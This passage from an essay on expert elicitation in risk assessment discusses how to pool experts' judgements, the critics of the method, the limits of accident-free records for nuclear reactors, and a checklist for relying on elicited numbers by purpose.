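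In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke also argues that companies wanting to avoid regulation can exploit uncertainty by demanding proof, as the tobacco industry did over cancer. The tactic works as long as the public treats anything unproven as an open question. Cooke would ask instead how much smoking raises the risk of cancer. He wants experts to commit to the method before they see its result. They need not personally believe the combined distribution, but an expert who rejects it afterwards has to show how the analysts broke the method's conditions or how to improve those conditions. One condition is that outsiders can reproduce every step.

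### Morgan's conditions

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run elicitations on subjects from climate change to the cost of small reactors, is more cautious. In a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he warned against using elicitation as a low-cost alternative to research. It can help when a decision can't wait for the research. Morgan's paper of the same year, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, presents elicitation as an addition to other forms of evidence. A panel's number can make a gap in knowledge look closed, so that nobody funds the research that would close it.

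Morgan bases his own interviews on a review of the science. He usually brings a junior colleague who has just read the literature and has no reputation in the field to defend. If an expert's answer conflicts with published work, the colleague points this out. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows the work but distrusts it, for instance because of how that research group calibrates its instruments. The analysts then record the reason, which a questionnaire would probably have missed.

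Morgan also asks whether anyone can predict the outcome in question. A historian of terrorism may know a great deal about past attacks and still have no basis for forecasting the next one. Morgan's doubts grow as the answer depends less on well-tested models and more on how people behave, so they apply strongly to forecasts about attackers who adapt to defences.

He generally prefers to show the range of experts' judgements without combining them, and he thinks analysts should never combine distributions that will go into a non-linear model. For example, suppose a pipe's yearly chance of breaking is the chance that a crack forms multiplied by the chance that a crack becomes a break. Expert A thinks cracks are common but mostly harmless, and puts these chances at 0.1 and 0.001. Expert B thinks cracks are rare but dangerous, and puts them at 0.001 and 0.1. Both experts therefore put the chance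 of a break at 1 in 10,000. If the analysts average each input first, they get 0.0505 × 0.0505, or about 1 in 400, which is 25 times either expert's estimate. They can avoid this by running the model separately for each expert.

Even a field with good feedback can be overconfident. Morgan cites physicists' recommended values for the speed of light. For more than two decades in the twentieth century, the published uncertainty ranges did not include the value physicists accept today.

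### The critics' case

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander argue that an elaborate procedure can make an estimate look more reliable without making it more accurate. They accept that averaging several experts' answers nearly always beats picking one expert, but they see no benefit in complicated formulas. They cite a review that found more than thirty papers using Bayesian belief networks to estimate the risk of shipping accidents from expert opinion. Most of the papers suggested that the technique was more objective, but none gave evidence that it was more accurate. Rae and Alexander would rather have experts describe the sources of risk, the safety measures and the strength of the evidence than compress this into a probability.

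Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, objects to giving a single figure. He uses "risk" only for cases where people know both what could happen and how likely it is. In other cases they may lack a basis for the probabilities, disagree about which outcomes matter, or not know what could happen at all. Stirling thinks a single probability hides these differences and closes a debate that the public ought to have, so he wants advisers to present several answers with the assumptions behind each. The substation table does roughly that for the experts' disagreement, but it can't do so for ignorance. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, treat ignorance as a separate condition in which nobody can give a meaningful probability or even a plausible range.

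People have good reason to trust engineers because they see every day that bridges stand up and cars start. In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) argue that people trust reactor safety figures in the same way, although no comparable experience supports them. They think nobody, however competent or honest, can know probabilities as small as the ones these figures give.

### Where experts have an advantage

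Rae and Alexander looked for reasons why experts might forecast accidents better than other people. One possibility is that experts know more facts. In an experiment that Rae and Alexander review, insurance underwriters estimated death rates of the kind they used at work and did only slightly better than lay people. Other research found that experts had no advantage when nobody knew the answer until after the estimate, although they still gave narrower ranges. Major accidents provide few past cases to know about. Experts also seldom find out whether their estimates were right, so experience doesn't correct them.

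Another possibility is that some people have a general talent for forecasting. Large forecasting competitions have identified people who do consistently well, but the questions were mostly about politics and current affairs, so they may have done well because they followed the news more closely. Major accidents are too rare for a similar competition to show who forecasts them well.

The strongest argument for relying on experts is that they understand the mechanisms involved. Engineers can calculate how a loaded structure will behave or how a fire will spread by applying known laws to present conditions. Rae and Alexander think this advantage is greatest when a problem involves a few physical laws from one field, and smallest when nobody is sure what belongs in the model. It should be greater, for example, when predicting how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet than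 when predicting what governments will do about it. They conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for well-understood local mechanisms.

The paper reviews other people's studies, and the evidence is uneven. None of the eight comparisons of experts with lay people in an earlier review measured whose estimates were more accurate. The positive half of the paper's conclusion rests mainly on the success of engineering calculation, which is different from judgement. One forecasting researcher cited in the paper thinks that expertise beyond a modest level doesn't improve forecasts.

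The finding is still useful for sorting the questions in an event tree. In the dam example, a soil specialist is a good person to ask whether water at a given pressure can carry away a given sand. Whether the operators would stop the erosion at night depends on staffing, alarms and how people react under stress, which are outside the specialist's expertise. Rae and Alexander are wary of splitting problems because the split itself can be wrong, but their conclusion is hard to apply unless someone has split the problem finely enough to separate the physical steps from the human ones.

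### Whether skill on seed questions carries over

Performance weights usually beat equal weights on held-back seed questions, but O'Hagan points out that these tests don't involve the quantities analysts wanted to know. Cooke calls the claim that skill on seed questions can't carry over to the real ones a "bald assumption", and doubts that anyone would give an accurate expert and a massively overconfident one the same weight. In some studies, he adds, the true answers to the real questions later became known, but that doesn't happen for the frequency of core melts.

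Cooke's argument is a better reason to distrust overconfident experts than to trust accurate ones. An expert whose ranges are far too narrow for quantities with plenty of data is unlikely to become careful about quantities with none. An expert who gives good ranges for pump failures has shown some skill at expressing uncertainty, but may still be wrong about how a reactor vessel cracks. Analysts could make the seed questions more like the real ones by requiring extrapolation, such as predicting the result of a destructive test from the results of gentler ones.

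The experts' outer quantiles are also doubtful because people may interpret "95%" as "very likely". O'Hagan asked people on one of his courses to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow Airport, a trip that usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. The sample was small, but both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. O'Hagan therefore prefers to ask for the median and quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts.

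The analysts must then choose a curve to fill in the tails. If an expert's quartiles are a third of the median and three times the median, a log-normal curve puts the 95% quantile at 15 times the median. A curve with heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, on a logarithmic scale) fits the same answers and puts it at 29 times. If a regulator compares the 95% quantile with a limit, whether it passes could depend on which curve the analysts chose.

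### What an accident-free record can prove

Suppose a fleet of reactors has run for 4,000 reactor-years without a particular accident. The same calculation that put the limit for core melts at about one in 100 after 300 reactor-years gives a 95% upper bound on the accident's frequency f:

e^(−4,000f) = 0.05, so f = 3.0 ÷ 4,000 = 7.5 in 10,000 a year

Supporting an accident frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year requires 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, which the world's 440 or so power reactors would take nearly 700 years to accumulate. If one accident happened in that time, the requirement would rise to about 470,000 reactor-years.

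The two frequencies differ by a factor of 75, and the accident record does little to show where in that range the true value lies. The chance of 4,000 accident-free years is 96% if the true frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, and 67% if it is 1 in 10,000. Someone who first thought these two values equally likely should then give them probabilities of 59% and 41%. Narrowing the range further depends on models and judgement.

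Failure rates are easier to check for aircraft than for reactors. If 2,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, they log 30 million hours in five years. If a certain kind of failure never occurs in that time, the record supports a rate below one in 10 million hours. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that the practices that make jetliners safe transfer to other technologies much less well than people believe. Reactors are few and their designs vary, so experience with any one design builds up slowly.

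Rae and Alexander report that the same problem affects standards for safety-critical systems, where even the least demanding targets are too low for anyone to demonstrate. In their view, an expert who gives a probability for such a system is really endorsing its design and the process that produced it.

Defenders can answer that analysts can check an estimate one part at a time. In an invented event tree for a reactor, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the pumps fail in one break out of 100, causing a melt, and the containment leaks after one melt in ten. Together these give one release in a million years, and supporting that figure directly would take 3 million reactor-years without a release. Supporting the three parts separately would take 3,000 reactor-years without a break, 300 pump starts without a failure and 30 containment tests without a leak.

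This large saving is the best argument for event trees. But it holds only if pumps that start in a test would also start after a real break, surrounded by hot steam and debris, and if no single fault disables two of the barriers. Experts have to judge both conditions, and many of the questions involved are about local mechanisms, the kind on which Rae and Alexander think expert judgement deserves trust.

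Downer and Ramana also argue that catastrophic reactor accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than officially predicted. The size of the gap depends on which estimate is compared with the record. Five reactor cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in more than 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. A French manufacturer put the frequency of core damage for its newer design at one per 1.6 million reactor-years, 400 times lower than the observed rate. WASH-1400's estimate for American plants of the 1970s was about one per 20,000, only five times lower. The newest designs may be safer than the old ones, but they have not run long enough to show it.

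### Failures that nobody listed

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check a foam seal around some cables. The foam caught fire, the fire spread to the cable insulation, and the plant stayed shut for a year. Devanney, a reactor designer with a stake in how regulators treat the industry, claims that almost all nuclear accidents followed sequences missing from the event trees. This fits Browns Ferry, where even an analyst who had thought of that sequence would have struggled to estimate its probability. The claim is too strong for Three Mile Island, since WASH-1400 had already ranked small breaks and human error among the main risks.

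Analysts left out some failures they knew about. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, complained around 2000 that reactor risk studies assumed that plants always followed the safety rules, although reports of violations exceeded a thousand a year. The studies also assumed that plants had no design faults and that pressure vessels never failed, although the Yankee Rowe plant had been forced to close because metal in its vessel was brittle. Analysts can add known failures like these to a model with extra work, but they can't add failures that nobody has imagined.

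People tend to underestimate the probability of anything a list leaves out. O'Hagan describes a 1978 experiment in which the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw seven kinds of cause. The other saw the first three and "all other problems", and gave the three named causes higher probabilities than the first group did. Experts will therefore probably assign too low a probability to an "anything else" branch in an event tree.

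The relative error from omitted accidents grows as engineers reduce the risk from the listed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the accidents in a tree would melt the core once in 10,000 years, and the accidents missing from it once in 100,000 years. The tree's total is then only 9% too low. If engineers reduce the listed accidents to one melt in a million years and the missing ones stay as frequent as before, the true frequency is 11 melts in a million years, so the tree's total is too low by a factor of 11.

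This matters most for general-purpose safeguards, because they also work against accidents that nobody listed. If the containment building in this example holds back nine releases in ten, removing it would add 9 releases per 10 million reactor-years according to the tree, but the true increase would be 99.

Defenders can reply that no method protects against everything designers fail to imagine, and that a published event tree at least lets outsiders look for gaps. But outsiders may not find them, just as decades of reviews at Oroville missed the weakness in the spillway.

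### Who gains from a low number

In April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident began, the operator of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant sued the state of Vermont, which wanted to close it. The plant was ageing and similar in design to Fukushima, but NRC had recently renewed its licence for 20 years. An appeals court ruled for the operator in 2013, holding that the state could not overrule NRC on reactor safety. The operator later closed the plant anyway because it was losing money.

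Downer and Ramana use the case to show how much authority a safety assessment can carry. They argue that faith in low accident probabilities also shaped the siting of plants such as Indian Point, 35 miles north of Manhattan. They see the same faith in American emergency plans, which provide evacuation zones and stocks of medicine for minor leaks but not for the worst accidents.

An infrastructure owner and its neighbours can have opposite interests in the same risk estimate. Suppose a safeguard costs the owner $5 million a year, and the accident it guards against would cost $100 billion, of which the owner would pay $10 billion. The owner gains from removing the safeguard if this adds less than 5 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the accident, but society as a whole gains only if it adds less than 5 in 100,000. If a panel estimates the increase at 1 in 10,000, removing the safeguard benefits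 the owner at society's expense. The owner then has little reason to look for mistakes that make the estimate too low.

Cooke says that his team has suspected only one expert, in all its applications, of letting business interests influence the answers. That is reassuring about individual experts, although subtle influence would be hard to spot. Interests can also affect which question the team asks, which average it reports and who pays for the study. In the pipe-break rule, for example, reactor owners benefit from low estimates of break frequency and can choose whether to use the new section.

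Pressure can also come from opponents of a project, who gain from a high estimate, and from companies resisting regulation, which may prefer no estimate at all, as Cooke's tobacco example shows. It helps if people who would lose from an overestimate and people who would lose from an underestimate can both comment on the questions and the choice of experts before anyone sees an answer.

### Margins, worst cases, robust methods and more data

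Engineers can avoid stating a probability by adding a fixed safety margin, such as building a flood wall one metre higher than the predicted flood. The size of the margin is still somebody's judgement, perhaps made long ago for a different river, and the protection it gives depends on how accurate the prediction is. If errors follow a bell curve, a one-metre margin is enough 98% of the time when the typical error is half a metre, but only 84% of the time when it is a metre.

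Worst-case design, such as the rule on breaks in the largest pipe, also began with judgement. According to *Book Review*, a review of Wellock's history of reactor regulation, American regulators brainstormed the worst thing that might realistically happen to a reactor and asked designers to prove that the plant would survive it. Deciding what was realistic required a judgement of probability, even though nobody wrote down a figure. Focusing on the worst case can also distract from lesser ones, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak. The main advantage of worst-case design is that strong pumps and a strong containment also help in accidents that nobody foresaw.

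Kutej and Rass mention robust decision making and info-gap theory as approaches for severe uncertainty. In robust decision making, analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them. Info-gap analysis measures how wrong the best estimate can be before an option stops being acceptable. In the substation example, the geometric mean of the experts' answers was 5.6 in 10,000 and the break-even point was 10 in 10,000. A decision not to build would still be right if the true figure were up to about 1.8 times the estimate.

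A planner could instead compare the worst possible regrets. If Expert A is right, the upgrade wastes £162,000 a year. If Expert D is right, leaving the substation alone wastes £1.62 million a year. A planner who wants to avoid the larger regret will upgrade, and doesn't need to estimate how likely either expert is to be right. But the planner still has to judge whether D's figure is credible, because if it is left out, not upgrading is never a mistake.

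More data is the best alternative to elicitation when someone can get it in time. Analysts still need judgement to decide which data count. Lewis and colleagues, for instance, used a failure at a German reactor to estimate the reliability of American ones. O'Hagan says that experimental data as informative as a careful elicitation will almost always cost much more, though he doesn't consider elicitation cheap. But costs vary widely, and inspecting the flood wall would cost far less than waiting for floods.

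All of the alternatives require judgement, so a regulator can reasonably combine them. Margins and worst-case rules can provide a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of a rare event. The regulator can then use elicited numbers to decide where to add more protection.

### A checklist by use

The same estimate can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. If the risk estimates for fifty dams are all ten times too low, the order of repairs stays the same. Ranking therefore requires less accuracy from the experts than any use that depends on the level of risk, though the ranking can still be wrong if the panel underestimates the risk at some dams and overestimates it at others.

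Elicited numbers can be even less accurate when they are used to choose research, because experts who identify the wrong gap in knowledge waste only some research money. The European project described in *We're only in it for the knowledge?* used elicitation to find such gaps on four environmental health topics.

Comparing a risk with a threshold requires an estimate of the risk's actual level, and sometimes of the tail of its distribution. The threshold can also influence the experts' estimates. O'Hagan asked people on his courses for the probability that more than 2 million people in England and Wales were Muslim at the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 8 million were. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both, on average. A regulator's limit could influence a panel in the same way, so it is better to elicit the frequency without mentioning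 the limit.

Deciding whether to remove a safeguard is the most demanding use of a risk estimate. The estimated level of risk has to be right, and the safeguard may also protect against accidents missing from the model. People may discover an error only when an accident happens, and by then owners may have made changes that are expensive to reverse.

| Use | Rely on the numbers if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
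| Ranking options | The same experts judged every option, and the order survives a change of pooling rule and reasonable changes to the weakest inputs | Treat the options as tied and choose on cost or ease |
| Choosing research | The panel includes rival schools of thought, and the team publishes each expert's answer and reasons | Add people from outside the field before spending the money |
| Setting a threshold or testing against one | The analysts fixed the pooling rule and the quantile in advance, data support most steps in the model, and the result stays on the same side of the limit under other reasonable choices | Collect data on the step that decides the result, and keep the stricter treatment until then |
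| Removing a safeguard | The estimate passes the threshold test by a wide margin, another safeguard covers unlisted accidents, reviewers with no stake in the saving agree, and operators can detect early warnings and reverse the change | Keep the safeguard, or relax it in stages |
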